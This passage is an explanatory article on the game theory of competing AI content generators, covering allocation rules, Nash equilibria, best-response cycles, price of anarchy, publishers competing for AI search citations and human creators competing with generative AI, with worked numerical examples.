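# AI content generators competing for the same users: incentives, equilibrium and user welfare

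## What is the game, and who plays it?

When several AI systems could serve the same person, the choice may be up to that person, a ranking algorithm, or another AI system acting on the person's behalf. Companies that want users study how that choice is made and select their models and content accordingly, and the best option for one company depends on what the others offer. Economists call such a situation a game and its participants players. Researchers want to know what content the players end up offering, and whether users fare as well as they would if a single planner had picked every model for their benefit.

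### Where companies play it

Licensing is the clearest case. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a three-layer market in which developers train generative models, platforms license them, and users pick a platform. Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock compete in this way to supply models to businesses. Canva, a design service, builds outside image models such as Stable Diffusion into its tools, and its users never choose the underlying model. The platforms are the players, and each one's move is to pick a model from a common catalogue.

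In recommendation feeds such as YouTube, TikTok and Spotify, the players are creators, some of whom now use AI to make what they upload. An algorithm decides whose work each user sees. YouTube creators are paid in proportion to their views (Hron, Krauth et al., 2022, *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*), and popular creators have detailed analytics they can use to work out what the algorithm favours.

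In a newer setting, AI agents act for both websites and users. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of 100 websites, each with a content agent that answers requests on the site's behalf and advertises the site in a short profile. The user's agent reads the profiles and picks which sites to query before seeing any documents. Sites compete for exposure, which they gain when the final answer cites their documents.

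Public leaderboards, which rank AI models by test results or by people's votes between competing answers, fit this game less closely. A top rank brings a developer attention, but the developer still has to turn that attention into customers. Developers do want the top rank, though, and they can study the rule that determines it.

### From shops on a street to generative models

The basic idea comes from *Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929), which describes two shops on a street with buyers spread evenly along it, each paying to carry purchases home. Total carrying costs are lowest when the shops stand a quarter and three quarters of the way along, because then nobody travels more than a quarter of the street. Hotelling argued that the shops would instead crowd together, because a shop that moves towards its rival keeps the customers behind it and wins some of those in between.

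Distance in this argument can stand for any quality on which tastes differ. Hotelling gave the example of two cider merchants, one selling a sweeter drink, and extended the reasoning to churches and to the Republican and Democratic parties. He concluded that buyers face "an excessive sameness".

Hotelling's sellers also set prices. d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that this makes the crowding result fail in his own model. When the shops are too close together, at least one can always gain by changing its price, so no pair of prices is stable. With prices fixed, two shops do meet in the middle. The models of competing AI generators described here leave out prices, which avoids this problem but makes them somewhat less realistic.

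The idea entered computer science through work on search engines. The classical principle of search is to rank documents by their estimated probability of being relevant, which works well for a fixed collection. Tennenholtz and Kurland (2019), in *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems*, survey what happens when publishers rewrite their pages in response to the ranking. They treat publishers as players and the ranking function as a mediator between them. In one of their examples, a page contains both common information and something found nowhere else. The engine ranks focused pages higher, so the publisher deletes the unique part, and every user loses it. They also ran a contest in which students wrote documents to rank highly for given queries, with bonus marks for winning. The students came to imitate earlier winners. More recently, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026),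 in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, study rankings designed to favour varied results.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) applied the approach to recommendation in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, where each player picks one item from a finite list. In 2022, Hron and colleagues and Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, independently removed the finite list. In both models, a piece of content is a point in a high-dimensional space, a user's taste is a direction in that space, and content scores higher the better it lines up with the taste. Wei and colleagues then modeled developers who offer generative models. In most earlier work on competing models, developers served users directly, but Wei and colleagues put the licensing platforms between developers and users.

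### Providers, generators and scores

The definitions below follow Wei and colleagues closely, with some changes of notation.

Users fall into types, written $\theta$, and type $\theta$ makes up a share $\pi_\theta$ of the population. A *generator* is an AI model that produces content. The game depends only on how much each type values a generator's output on average. One could estimate this average by having users of each type rate many outputs, but in practice researchers use a stand-in for the users. Wei and colleagues drew 2,000 images at a time from an image model and rated them with an image classifier. For users who wanted cats and dogs, for example, an image's rating was the classifier's confidence that it showed a cat or a dog.

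The players are *providers*, which are companies, platforms or agents that choose which generator or content to offer and want users. There are $N$ providers, and $v_i(\theta)$ is the value to type $\theta$ of what provider $i$ offers. A *profile* of the game is a list of every provider's choice, which is different from a website profile in Guo and colleagues' work.

The *score* $s_i(\theta)$ is the number used to judge provider $i$ for users of type $\theta$. It can differ from value, because a feed works from an estimate of what a user will like, and an agent choosing among websites has only the sites' own descriptions to go on. The simplest models set score and value equal for convenience.

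### How the rule divides the users

An *allocation rule* turns scores into shares, with $p_i(\theta)$ the share of type $\theta$ that goes to provider $i$. Under the *hardmax rule* the highest score takes everyone. If $A(\theta)$ is the set of providers tied for the highest score, then

$$p_i(\theta)=\begin{cases}1/|A(\theta)| & \text{if } i \in A(\theta)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A lead of any size is enough: a score of 0.90 takes every user from a score of 0.85, and so would 0.8501.

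Under the *softmax rule* higher scores win more often, but not always:

$$p_i(\theta)=\frac{e^{s_i(\theta)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_k(\theta)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, the rule approaches hardmax, and as it grows, the providers' shares approach equality. At $\tau = 0.1$, a provider scoring 0.90 against a rival's 0.85 gets about 62% of the users, while one scoring 0.80 against 0.35 gets about 99%. Hron and colleagues justify such a rule on the grounds that platforms add randomness on purpose to try out content, items lower on a page still get some traffic, and people are not perfectly consistent.

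Many services show a short list and let the user pick. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, model this as a *top-K* rule. The platform shows each user the $K$ highest-scoring items, a set $T_K(\theta)$, and the user chooses from that list with some noise, whose size is $\beta$:

$$p_i(\theta)=\frac{e^{s_i(\theta)/\beta}}{\sum_{k\in T_K(\theta)}e^{s_k(\theta)/\beta}}\quad\text{if } i\in T_K(\theta),\qquad p_i(\theta)=0\ \text{otherwise.}$$

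A list of one item gives the hardmax rule, and a list long enough to include every player gives the softmax rule with temperature $\beta$.

### What providers want

The simplest payoff is *exposure*, the share of users who see a provider's content, whatever they get from it. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz use it in the form of one unit of money per display. A *value-weighted payoff* counts each user won in proportion to the value that user receives. In symbols,

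$$E_i=\sum_\theta \pi_\theta\,p_i(\theta),\qquad U_i=\sum_\theta \pi_\theta\,p_i(\theta)\,v_i(\theta).$$

According to Yao and colleagues, platforms reward new creators more for exposure and established creators more often for engagement, which is closer to value.

Either payoff can also include a production cost. Jagadeesan and colleagues subtract one from the number of users won. They represent content as a vector $x$ whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. Making it costs $\lVert x\rVert^{b}$, with $b\ge 1$. The producer incurs this cost once, however many people watch, because copies of digital goods cost almost nothing. A larger $b$ makes it harder to please every taste at once. Hron and colleagues omit the cost and fix the vector's length, so creators choose only its direction.

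### A worked example

Wei and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. Types A and B each make up half the users. Generator 1 is worth 0.90 to type A and 0.35 to type B. Generator 2 is worth 0.85 to type A and 0.80 to type B. Two providers each pick one of the generators. Scores equal values, the hardmax rule applies, and payoffs are value-weighted.

If the providers pick different generators, the one with generator 1 has the higher score for type A, so it wins that half of the users and earns 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The other provider wins type B and earns 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. If both pick generator 2, they tie for both types and split each evenly, so each provider earns half of the generator's average value of 0.825, which is 0.4125. If both pick generator 1, whose average value is 0.625, each earns 0.3125.

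| Payoffs (provider X, provider Y) | Y picks generator 1 | Y picks generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **X picks generator 1** | 0.3125, 0.3125 | 0.45, 0.40 |
| **X picks generator 2** | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.4125, 0.4125 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a provider the highest payoff, given what the others have chosen. If the other provider offers generator 2, the best response is generator 1, which yields 0.45 rather than 0.4125. If the other offers generator 1, the best response is generator 2, which yields 0.40 rather than 0.3125. When the providers choose different generators, each is playing its best response, so neither can gain by changing its choice alone. This is a *pure Nash equilibrium*. The game has two such equilibria, which differ only in which provider offers which generator. Both are *differentiated*, meaning that each provider offers a different generator; in a *homogeneous*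 equilibrium, all providers offer the same one. Generator 1 is much weaker on average, but one provider still offers it in equilibrium because it leads by 0.05 with half of the population.

Small changes to the set-up overturn this result. If a softmax rule at temperature 0.1 replaces the hardmax rule, with the same generators and users, the provider with generator 1 keeps only 62% of type A. Its payoff drops to about 0.28, below the 0.4125 it could get by switching. Generator 2 is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both providers offer it.

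Providers can also randomise. In a *mixed Nash equilibrium*, each provider chooses among generators with set probabilities, and none can gain by changing only its own probabilities. Hron and colleagues suggest interpreting the probabilities as how a creator divides its time among several kinds of content. In the example, each provider picks generator 1 with probability 0.3. Both generators then give an average payoff of 0.40875, so neither provider has a reason to prefer one. Every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed, but it may have no pure one.

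Yao and colleagues use an even broader notion, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which is a probability distribution over profiles under which no provider would do better by committing in advance to one fixed choice. Pure and mixed Nash equilibria meet that condition, so a guarantee proved for coarse correlated equilibria covers them too.

### What users get

*User welfare* is the average value that users receive:

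$$W=\sum_\theta \pi_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(\theta)\,v_i(\theta)$$

With hardmax and truthful scores, every user gets the best offer available, and welfare is the average value of those offers, which Wei and colleagues call the coverage value. They also use it as their measure under softmax, where it overstates welfare because some users get a provider that suits them less. If the providers cycle through best responses without settling, Wei and colleagues average the coverage value over the cycle. Yao and colleagues measure welfare as the total utility of all users, including the part the platform cannot predict, such as the effect of a user's mood. By their measure, a longer list is worth more to a user because one of the extra items may suit them.

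The *cooperative design* is the benchmark: the profile a planner would pick if all generators were chosen jointly to maximise user welfare. It has nothing to do with companies colluding for profit. Dividing its welfare by that of the worst equilibrium gives the *price of anarchy*:

$$\text{price of anarchy}=\frac{\text{welfare under the cooperative design}}{\text{welfare in the worst equilibrium}}$$

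A value of 1 means that users lose nothing because of competition, and a value of 2 means that they may get only half of what was possible.

In the worked example, when the providers pick different generators, user welfare is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.85. It would be 0.825 if both picked generator 2 and only 0.625 if both picked generator 1. The differentiated equilibrium is therefore also the cooperative optimum, and the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is exactly 1. Welfare is slightly lower in the mixed equilibrium, at 0.8175, because the providers sometimes pick the same generator by chance. Including this equilibrium raises the price of anarchy to about 1.04.

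The kind of payoff matters more. Under value-weighted payoffs and the hardmax rule, the providers' payoffs add up to user welfare, so the providers as a group lose whatever users lose. If payoffs depend on exposure instead, each provider gets half of the users in all four cells of the table. Neither provider has a reason to move, so every profile is an equilibrium, including the one in which both offer generator 1. The price of anarchy becomes 0.85 / 0.625 = 1.36.

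Value-weighted payoffs do not always protect users either. Wei and colleagues show that adding a third generator to this same example can lower welfare, and users can also lose out in a three-user game from Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz. One provider has a single item, worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the three users. The other can offer a first item worth 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, or a second worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the hardmax rule, the first item wins two users and the second wins only one, so a provider paid for exposure offers the first. The users then receive 2.0 in total, but would have received 2.6 if it had offered the second, so the price of anarchy is 2.6/2.0 = 1.3. Paying that provider by value would not change its choice, because it would earn 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 from the first item and only 0.9 from the second.

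## Does the competition settle into an equilibrium?

In the two-generator example, if both providers start with the same generator, one of them switches and then neither can gain by switching again. Some other games never settle, because whichever generators the providers choose, at least one provider can gain by switching. A result about equilibrium predicts what users will see only if an equilibrium exists and providers can find it.

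### A game in which someone always gains by switching

Wei and colleagues give a small game with no pure equilibrium. Three types of user each make up a third of the population, and two providers choose among three generators with these values:

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type A** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Type B** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Type C** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

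The hardmax rule applies and payoffs are value-weighted. Generator 1 wins types A and C against generator 2 and earns (0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.10, while generator 2 keeps only type B and earns 0.067. Generator 2 beats generator 3 in the same way, and generator 3 beats generator 1, as in rock, paper, scissors. Two providers with the same generator earn 0.05 each.

If the providers offer the same generator, either one can double its payoff by switching to the generator that beats it. If they offer different ones, the provider earning 0.067 can get 0.10 by switching to the third generator. Suppose provider X starts with generator 1 and provider Y with generator 2. Y switches to 3, X to 2, Y to 1, X to 3, Y to 2 and X to 1, completing a *best-response cycle* that returns them to the start. Rewarding providers for exposure would not stop the cycle, since the winning generator also gets two thirds of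 the users.

The cycling doesn't harm users in this example. Welfare is 0.167 at every step, the most that two providers can deliver with these generators. In the mixed equilibrium where each provider picks each of the three generators with probability one third, welfare would be 0.144, because both would pick the same one a third of the time.

Under the hardmax rule, a generator's tiny lead with one user type can start a cycle. In another example from Wei and colleagues, two of three platforms offer generator 3, and the third must choose what to offer. Generator 1 would win user types C and D. Generator 6 is worse for both types but would still win them, and it would also win type F, which values it at 0.13638, against 0.13636 for generator 3. The platform therefore earns about 0.077 with generator 6, instead of 0.070 with generator 1. Once it offers generator 6, one of its rivals switches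 from generator 3 to generator 1 and takes types C and D. The platform with generator 6 then switches to generator 3, which leaves two platforms with generator 3 and one with generator 1, and the cycle repeats.

Wei and colleagues also found cycles in some simulations of platforms choosing among trained image generators, though other runs settled. In separate simulations with six artificial generators and twelve user types, they always found an equilibrium. The competition may therefore have no equilibrium, but these experiments do not show how common that would be in an actual market.

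### Why softmax does not always help

The softmax rule removes the sudden jumps, but the cycles remain at low temperatures. Suppose some provider can always gain at least $\Delta$ by switching under hardmax. At a low enough temperature, every softmax payoff lies within $\Delta/4$ of the hardmax payoff, so that provider still gains at least $\Delta/2$ from the same switch.

At very high temperatures, each of the $N$ providers gets nearly $1/N$ of every user type, so its payoff is roughly its generator's average value divided by $N$. If one generator has the highest average, every provider does best by choosing it, which restores a pure equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors game, all three averages are 0.1, and the softmax payoffs give no pure equilibrium at any finite temperature. But the gain from switching shrinks from 0.033 under hardmax to about 0.005 at $\tau = 0.1$ and less than 0.00001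 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 1$, almost any cost of changing models would end the cycle.

Unequal averages don't guarantee an equilibrium at moderate temperatures. Wei and colleagues give an example at $\tau = 0.1$ in which the generators average about 0.78, 0.54 and 0.74, and the best responses still cycle. The coverage value moves between 0.835 and 0.9345 as the providers switch, so this time users do lose something for part of the cycle.

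### Potential functions

Some games cannot cycle, and the usual way to prove it is to find a *potential function*. This is a single number $\phi$ for each profile that changes by exactly as much as a provider's payoff whenever that provider alone changes its choice:

$$\phi(\text{after})-\phi(\text{before})=u_i(\text{after})-u_i(\text{before})$$

Here $u_i$ is provider $i$'s payoff, and "before" and "after" are two profiles that differ only in provider $i$'s choice.

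The two-generator example has a potential function. Let $\phi$ be 0 when both providers offer generator 1, 0.05 when both offer generator 2, and 0.0875 when they differ. If one provider switches from generator 1 to generator 2 while its rival keeps generator 1, it gains 0.40 − 0.3125 = 0.0875, and $\phi$ rises by the same amount. For every other switch, the change in the provider's payoff also equals the change in $\phi$. $\phi$ is highest at the two equilibria, where the providers offer different generators.

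Every profitable switch raises $\phi$, so the providers can never return to an earlier profile. If there are finitely many profiles, the switches must eventually stop, and the profile where they stop is a pure Nash equilibrium. This holds whichever provider moves first, and whether a provider picks its best option or merely a better one. The rock-paper-scissors game cannot have a potential function because its six switches each gain 0.033 and lead back to the start, where $\phi$ would have to be 0.2 higher than before.

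When providers choose from a continuous range, they could keep making smaller and smaller improvements forever. Theorists therefore count only gains above some threshold $\varepsilon$. If $\phi$ has an upper limit, only finitely many such gains are possible, and the process stops at an *ε-equilibrium*, where no provider can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own strategy. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory of these games in 1996. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz later designed an allocation rule for recommendation, the Shapley mediator, under which best responses always converge.

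### Publishers competing for citations

AI search services such as Perplexity write answers and cite sources. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) examines whether publishers who edit their pages to win these citations ever stop editing.

In their model a document is a point in a space of meanings. Publisher $i$ has an original document $x_i^0$ and chooses what to publish, $x_i$. The platform takes the $k$ documents closest to the user's question, averages them, and mixes the result with its own knowledge $z$ to produce an answer $y$:

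$$y=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in S_k}x_j+(1-\alpha)\,z$$

$S_k$ is the set of documents used, and $\alpha$ is the weight they get. The platform then divides exposure among all $n$ publishers according to how close each document is to the answer. A publisher's payoff is its share $p_i$ minus a cost for departing from what it originally wanted to write:

$$u_i=p_i-\lambda_i\,d(x_i,x_i^0)$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance divided by the number of dimensions, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much publisher $i$ minds changing its document. In ordinary search, publishers aim at a fixed query, but here their edits can also move the answer they are aiming at. Dekel and colleagues assume only that publishers keep making edits that improve their payoffs, even if better edits are available.

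Under the hardmax rule, this process can go on forever. For example, suppose three publishers are on a line at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with original documents at 0.5 and $\lambda = 1$, and the answer is the average of all three documents. The publisher at 0.5 moves to 0.65, halfway between the other two. The average is now also 0.65, so this publisher matches the answer exactly and gets all the exposure. The publisher at 0.6 then moves to 0.675, halfway between its rivals, and gets all the exposure instead. Each move gains more than 0.75. The documents draw closer together until they almost stop changing, but all the exposure keeps passing from one publisher to the next.

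The softmax rule has no potential function in this model, unless the temperature is infinite, which gives everyone an equal share. The lack of one does not prove that cycles occur, but Dekel and colleagues construct examples at low temperatures. In one, a publisher alternates between its original text and a compromise that earns citations, while a rival keeps moving towards the compromise and back.

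They prove convergence for a *linear rule*:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{n}+m\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(x_j,y)-d(x_i,y)\right),\qquad 0<m\le\frac{1}{n}$$

Everyone starts from an equal share, and a publisher gains or loses in proportion to how much closer it is to the answer than the others are on average. If the platform uses every document ($k = n$), this game has a potential function:

$$\Psi=-(1-\alpha)m\sum_i d(x_i,z)-\frac{\alpha m(n-2)}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,d(x_i,x_i^0)$$

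The game has a potential function, a quantity that increases whenever a publisher improves its own payoff. It rises as documents move towards the platform's own knowledge, towards one another, or back towards their originals. Publishers who keep improving their payoffs therefore reach an ε-equilibrium, and an exact pure equilibrium also exists.

The proof does not extend to platforms that use only some of the documents ($k < n$), where an edit can change which documents enter the answer. Dekel and colleagues give an example of an eight-step cycle under the linear rule with three publishers and $k = 2$. This is a serious limit, because web search services normally retrieve a handful of documents from a huge collection. The guarantee is much better suited to a specialised field with few publishers.

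Dekel and colleagues also ran 500 simulations per setting, usually with five publishers, and allowed up to 1,000 rounds of edits. Almost none converged under hardmax. Under the softmax and linear rules, all of them converged when the platform used every document, and a smaller proportion did when it used fewer. Convergence was faster under softmax than under linear rules when the platform used every document. The number of rounds needed grew roughly in line with the number of publishers.

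The softmax result is encouraging, but the simulations used high temperatures. In the main simulations, the closest document could get at most about 2.7 times the share of the furthest, and even the most selective setting tested allowed a ratio of only about 7.4. The cycles in the proofs arise when the rule is close to winner-takes-all, so these runs are weak evidence about a platform that gives nearly all its citations to the best match.

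Stability was not always good for users. The hardmax rule usually produced more relevant answers and citations than the softmax or linear rules, even though publishers rarely settled under it. But hardmax gave less relevant answers when those answers depended entirely on the publishers' documents and used all of them. Publishers did worse under hardmax because they moved further from what they had originally wanted to write.

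### Learning without settling

A creator on a feed usually sees how its own uploads performed, but not how other uploads would have done. For their top-K model, Yao and colleagues therefore do not require best responses. They assume that creators have *no regret* in the long run. Regret after $T$ rounds compares what a creator earned with what it could have earned by repeating the best single choice against the same behaviour by its rivals:

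$$R_i(T)=\max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(x,x_{-i}^{t})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(x^{t})$$

Here $x^t$ is the profile in round $t$, and $x_{-i}^t$ is that profile without creator $i$'s choice. A creator has no regret if $R_i(T)/T$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows. When choices are random, the definition uses expected payoffs. Creators can achieve no regret through fairly simple trial and error, such as the algorithm Exp3, which raises the probability of options that have yielded high payoffs and occasionally tries the others.

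If every creator learns in this way, the frequencies of their profiles approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so a welfare guarantee for these equilibria applies on average even if creators never settle. When each user's list has at least two items and users' choices include some noise, long-run average welfare is more than half of the best possible. At least one coarse correlated equilibrium exists whenever the choices are finite, but in the top-K model with a continuous range of content, even a mixed Nash equilibrium may not exist, because a small edit can push an item off a user's list.

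The rock-paper-scissors game shows how weak the no-regret condition is. Providers who go round the six-step cycle earn about 0.083 on average, whereas sticking with any single generator against the same rival behaviour would have earned them 0.072. So neither provider has regret, even though both keep switching for ever. The guarantee concerns averages over time, and users may be badly served in particular rounds.

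User welfare also depends on how creators learn. Yao and colleagues simulated five creators, each choosing among 500 films, with users modelled on real film ratings. When creators chose at random 10% of the time, the best possible welfare was 1.10 times what users received on average. The ratio rose to 1.51 when creators chose at random either 0.3% or 90% of the time.

### Human creators against generative AI

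In a *Tullock contest*, each competitor's share of the prize equals its share of total effort. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts this model to human creators competing with an AI that learns from their work.

On a single topic, creator $i$ produces an amount $x_i$, which counts both quantity and quality. The human total is $s$. The AI produces $a s^{r}$, so it makes more when it has more human work to learn from. The topic attracts user attention of $\mu s^{g}$, which also grows with the amount of human content. Both $r$ and $g$ lie between 0 and 1. With production cost $c_i(x_i)$, a human creator's payoff is

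$$u_i=\frac{x_i}{s+a s^{r}}\;\mu s^{g}-c_i(x_i)$$

With several topics, a creator's payoff is the total attention they get across topics minus their total cost. Yao and colleagues prove that there is exactly one pure equilibrium if, on every topic, the AI's output responds to extra human content at least as strongly as the audience does ($r \ge g$), and each extra unit of content costs at least as much as the last. The proof shows that the game is *strictly monotone* instead of using a potential function. Strict monotonicity guarantees a single equilibrium and lets several standard learning methods converge to it, including some in which creators observe only their own payoffs.

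Suppose two creators compete for attention worth 100 in total, and each unit of content costs 1 to produce. Without AI, each creator produces 25 units in equilibrium and earns a profit of 25. If an AI that always matches total human output ($a = 1$, $r = 1$, $g = 0$) enters, it takes half the attention. The market still settles into a stable equilibrium, but each creator's output and profit fall by half, to 12.5.

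Stability can disappear once creators may use the AI themselves. Yao and colleagues let each creator either produce its own work or use AI at no cost. They construct a case with two creators and more than one topic that never settles:

1. Creator A turns to AI, and creator B responds to the tougher competition by producing less.
2. The AI now has less human work to learn from, so A gives it up and goes back to producing.
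3. B takes up AI in turn, which hurts A.
4. A changes its own strategy, B drops AI, and the sequence begins again.

This loop depends on AI getting worse as soon as people produce less. A model already trained on years of past work would not deteriorate so quickly, so a real loop would probably be much slower.

If there is only one topic and costs rise as a power of output, an equilibrium exists whenever $r + g \ge 1$. In this equilibrium, the creators with the highest costs use AI and the most efficient ones keep producing their own work. More creators turn to AI when it becomes more capable, or when the number of creators grows much faster than the audience. Other equilibria can exist. In simulations with 100 creators, those with high costs were still the most likely to use AI, but the choices of creators with intermediate costs were hard to predict.

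As the AI improved in these simulations, total human output fell, but the few people who kept producing each made more content and earned more than before. In the version with a separate AI competitor and five topics of different popularity, human creators concentrated on popular topics until the AI became strong enough, then moved towards niche topics, where the AI had less human content to learn from. The "symbiosis" that the paper's title raises as a possibility therefore excludes the many creators who stop producing their own work.

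### What an observer would see

In a market with no pure equilibrium, providers would keep changing models or styles and returning to ones they had dropped. In the rock-paper-scissors game, each provider's payoff rises to 0.10 when it switches and falls back to 0.067 when its rival responds. On a citation platform, publishers might keep rewriting the same pages, with a different publisher gaining the top citation each time. In the contest between people and AI, creators would repeatedly adopt and abandon AI tools.

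Frequent switching between models is weak evidence that the competition never settles. Developers keep releasing new models, and providers would adopt them even in a market that settled after every release. Stronger evidence would be a provider returning to an old model while the catalogue, prices and users' tastes stay the same. Providers playing a mixed equilibrium would also switch back and forth, but unlike in a best-response cycle, a rival's latest move would not help predict a provider's next one. A large market that is slowly converging could also look like it is cycling for a while.

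To tell whether the competition has settled, an observer would need to track exposure as well as content. In the three-publisher example, the documents become nearly identical while citations still move from one publisher to another at every edit. Someone who compared only the documents would wrongly conclude that the competition was over.

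## Do competing generators become alike or specialise?

The three publishers in the last example ended up with almost the same document, while the two providers in the earlier worked example chose different generators. The same two incentives explain both outcomes. Every provider has a reason to offer the generator that suits most users. But providers that offer the same generator share its users, so each earns less as more of them choose it, and a provider may earn more by serving a smaller group alone.

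### Average value and deviation advantage

Wei and colleagues separate these forces by splitting a provider's value-weighted payoff into two parts. The first is $T_i$, the average value of its generator across the whole population. If provider $i$ received an equal share, $1/N$, of every user type, it would earn $T_i/N$. The second part, the *deviation advantage* $\delta_i$, corrects for the types of which it gets more or less than an equal share:

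$$T_i=\sum_\theta \pi_\theta\,v_i(\theta),\qquad \delta_i=\sum_\theta \pi_\theta\,\bigl(N p_i(\theta)-1\bigr)\,v_i(\theta)$$

The two sums add up to $N\sum_\theta \pi_\theta\,p_i(\theta)\,v_i(\theta)$, which is $N$ times the payoff, so

$$U_i=\frac{1}{N}\,(T_i+\delta_i).$$

Under the hardmax rule, each type that a provider wins outright adds $N-1$ times its value to $\delta_i$, weighted by the type's share of the population. Each type it loses subtracts the value once, and a type on which all providers tie adds nothing.

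In the worked example, generator 1 has a lower average than generator 2 (0.625 against 0.825). If the providers choose different generators, generator 1 wins type A and loses type B, so its deviation advantage is 0.5 × 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.275. Generator 2's deviation advantage is −0.025. The payoffs are therefore (0.625 + 0.275)/2 = 0.45 for generator 1 and (0.825 − 0.025)/2 = 0.40 for generator 2, as in the table.

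A profile is an equilibrium if no provider can raise $T_i+\delta_i$ by switching generators, with $\delta_i$ recalculated after the switch. In the worked example, generator 1's deviation advantage outweighs its lower average, so one provider keeps offering it.

Wei and colleagues then change the values but keep both averages the same, so the gap between them is still 0.20. Generator 1 is now worth 0.60 to type A and 0.65 to type B, and generator 2 is worth 0.70 and 0.95. Both types prefer generator 2, and generator 1's deviation advantage falls to −0.625. A provider offering generator 1 against generator 2 earns nothing, so both providers choose generator 2. Average scores alone are therefore not enough to predict whether providers will specialise.

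The test for a homogeneous equilibrium is simpler, because the deviation advantage is zero when everyone offers the same generator $m$. If there are no ties between different generators, the profile is stable when every other generator $k$ satisfies

$$N\sum_{\theta:\ v_k(\theta)>v_m(\theta)}\pi_\theta\,v_k(\theta)\ \le\ T_m.$$

The left side is $N$ times what a provider would earn by switching to $k$ alone, so it grows with the number of providers while the right side stays the same. Suppose the catalogue in the original example gains a third generator, worth 0.91 to type A and 0.77 to type B. With two providers, both offer the third generator and earn 0.42 each, since switching to generator 2 would bring only 0.40. With three providers, each would earn 0.28 from the third generator, so one of them would switch to generator 2 for 0.40. The other two would then keep offering the third. In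 this model, if another generator beats $m$ for even one user type, a provider will gain by switching to it once there are enough competitors.

### How large a majority makes every provider alike?

When one user type dominates the population, providers have more reason to choose the generator that serves it best. Wei and colleagues give a formula for how dominant the type must be. They assume that generator $m$ beats every other generator by at least $\rho$ for the dominant type, and that for the remaining types its value differs from a rival's by at most $\Gamma$. By their formula, it is an equilibrium for every provider to offer $m$ if the dominant type's share $\pi^\star$ satisfies

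$$\pi^\star\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{1+2\Gamma/\rho}.$$

If $\Gamma/\rho=1$, the threshold is two thirds. It falls to one third at $\Gamma/\rho=0.25$ and rises to eight ninths at $\Gamma/\rho=4$.

The proof contains a mistake, however. It assumes that a provider that switches generators keeps an equal share of the minority users and gains only the difference in value between the two generators. Under the hardmax rule, the provider goes from $1/N$ of those users to all of them. Suppose there are two providers and two thirds of users are of the dominant type. Generator $m$ is worth 0.2 to the dominant type and 0.8 to the rest, while generator $k$ is worth 0.1 and 0.9. Both differences are 0.1, so the formula predicts that both providers will stay with $m$, where each earns 0.2. But if one switches to $k$, it gets all the minority users and earns 0.9/3 = 0.3.

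The correct threshold depends on the number of providers and on the values themselves, as well as on the differences between them. With two user types, let $a$ be the value of $m$ to the dominant type, and let $b_m$ and $b_k$ be the values of $m$ and $k$ to the minority, with $b_k>b_m$. A provider that stays earns $[\pi^\star a+(1-\pi^\star)b_m]/N$, and one that switches earns $(1-\pi^\star)b_k$. Staying is at least as good when

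$$\pi^\star\ \ge\ \frac{N b_k-b_m}{a+N b_k-b_m}.$$

In the example, the dominant type would need to make up five sixths of the population with two providers and about 98% with ten. If the values were instead 0.9 and 0.2 for $m$, and 0.8 and 0.3 for $k$, about 31% would be enough with two providers. A minority that gets a lot of value from a second generator can therefore keep it in the market, even when the generators differ little in quality.

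The rule is simpler when payoffs are based on exposure. If every provider uses $m$, the generator that the dominant type likes best, each gets $1/N$ of the users, and a provider that switches can win at most the users outside that type. No provider therefore gains by switching if the dominant type makes up at least $1-1/N$ of the population, which is half with two providers and 90% with ten.

Wei and colleagues also ran the competition with trained image generators. They fine-tuned one model into five variants that favoured different subjects, such as ships and trucks or cats and dogs, and created six user groups with different tastes. With three platforms, adding a variant for a neglected subject spread users more evenly across the platforms. Adding a close substitute for the leading variant made the spread less even.

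This experiment is weaker evidence about variety than it seems, because its main measure of diversity shows how concentrated the market is, not how similar the generators are. The measure is the sum of the platforms' squared market shares, where a lower number means a more even split. Three platforms with exactly the same generator would split the users equally and get the best possible result. The measure also tends to improve when more platforms enter, because its minimum with $N$ platforms is $1/N$.

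### Similar outputs share the reward

Two providers with the same generator can still produce different things, because a generator's output varies from one request to the next. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models competition at this level. Each of $n$ providers uses AI to produce one piece of content, which belongs to one of many kinds. Kind $k$ is worth $d_k$ to a provider that is alone in producing it. If $C_k$ providers produce it, each gets

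$$\frac{d_k}{C_k^{\,\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, they split the value equally. A larger $\gamma$ punishes duplication more, and in the limit only unique content earns anything.

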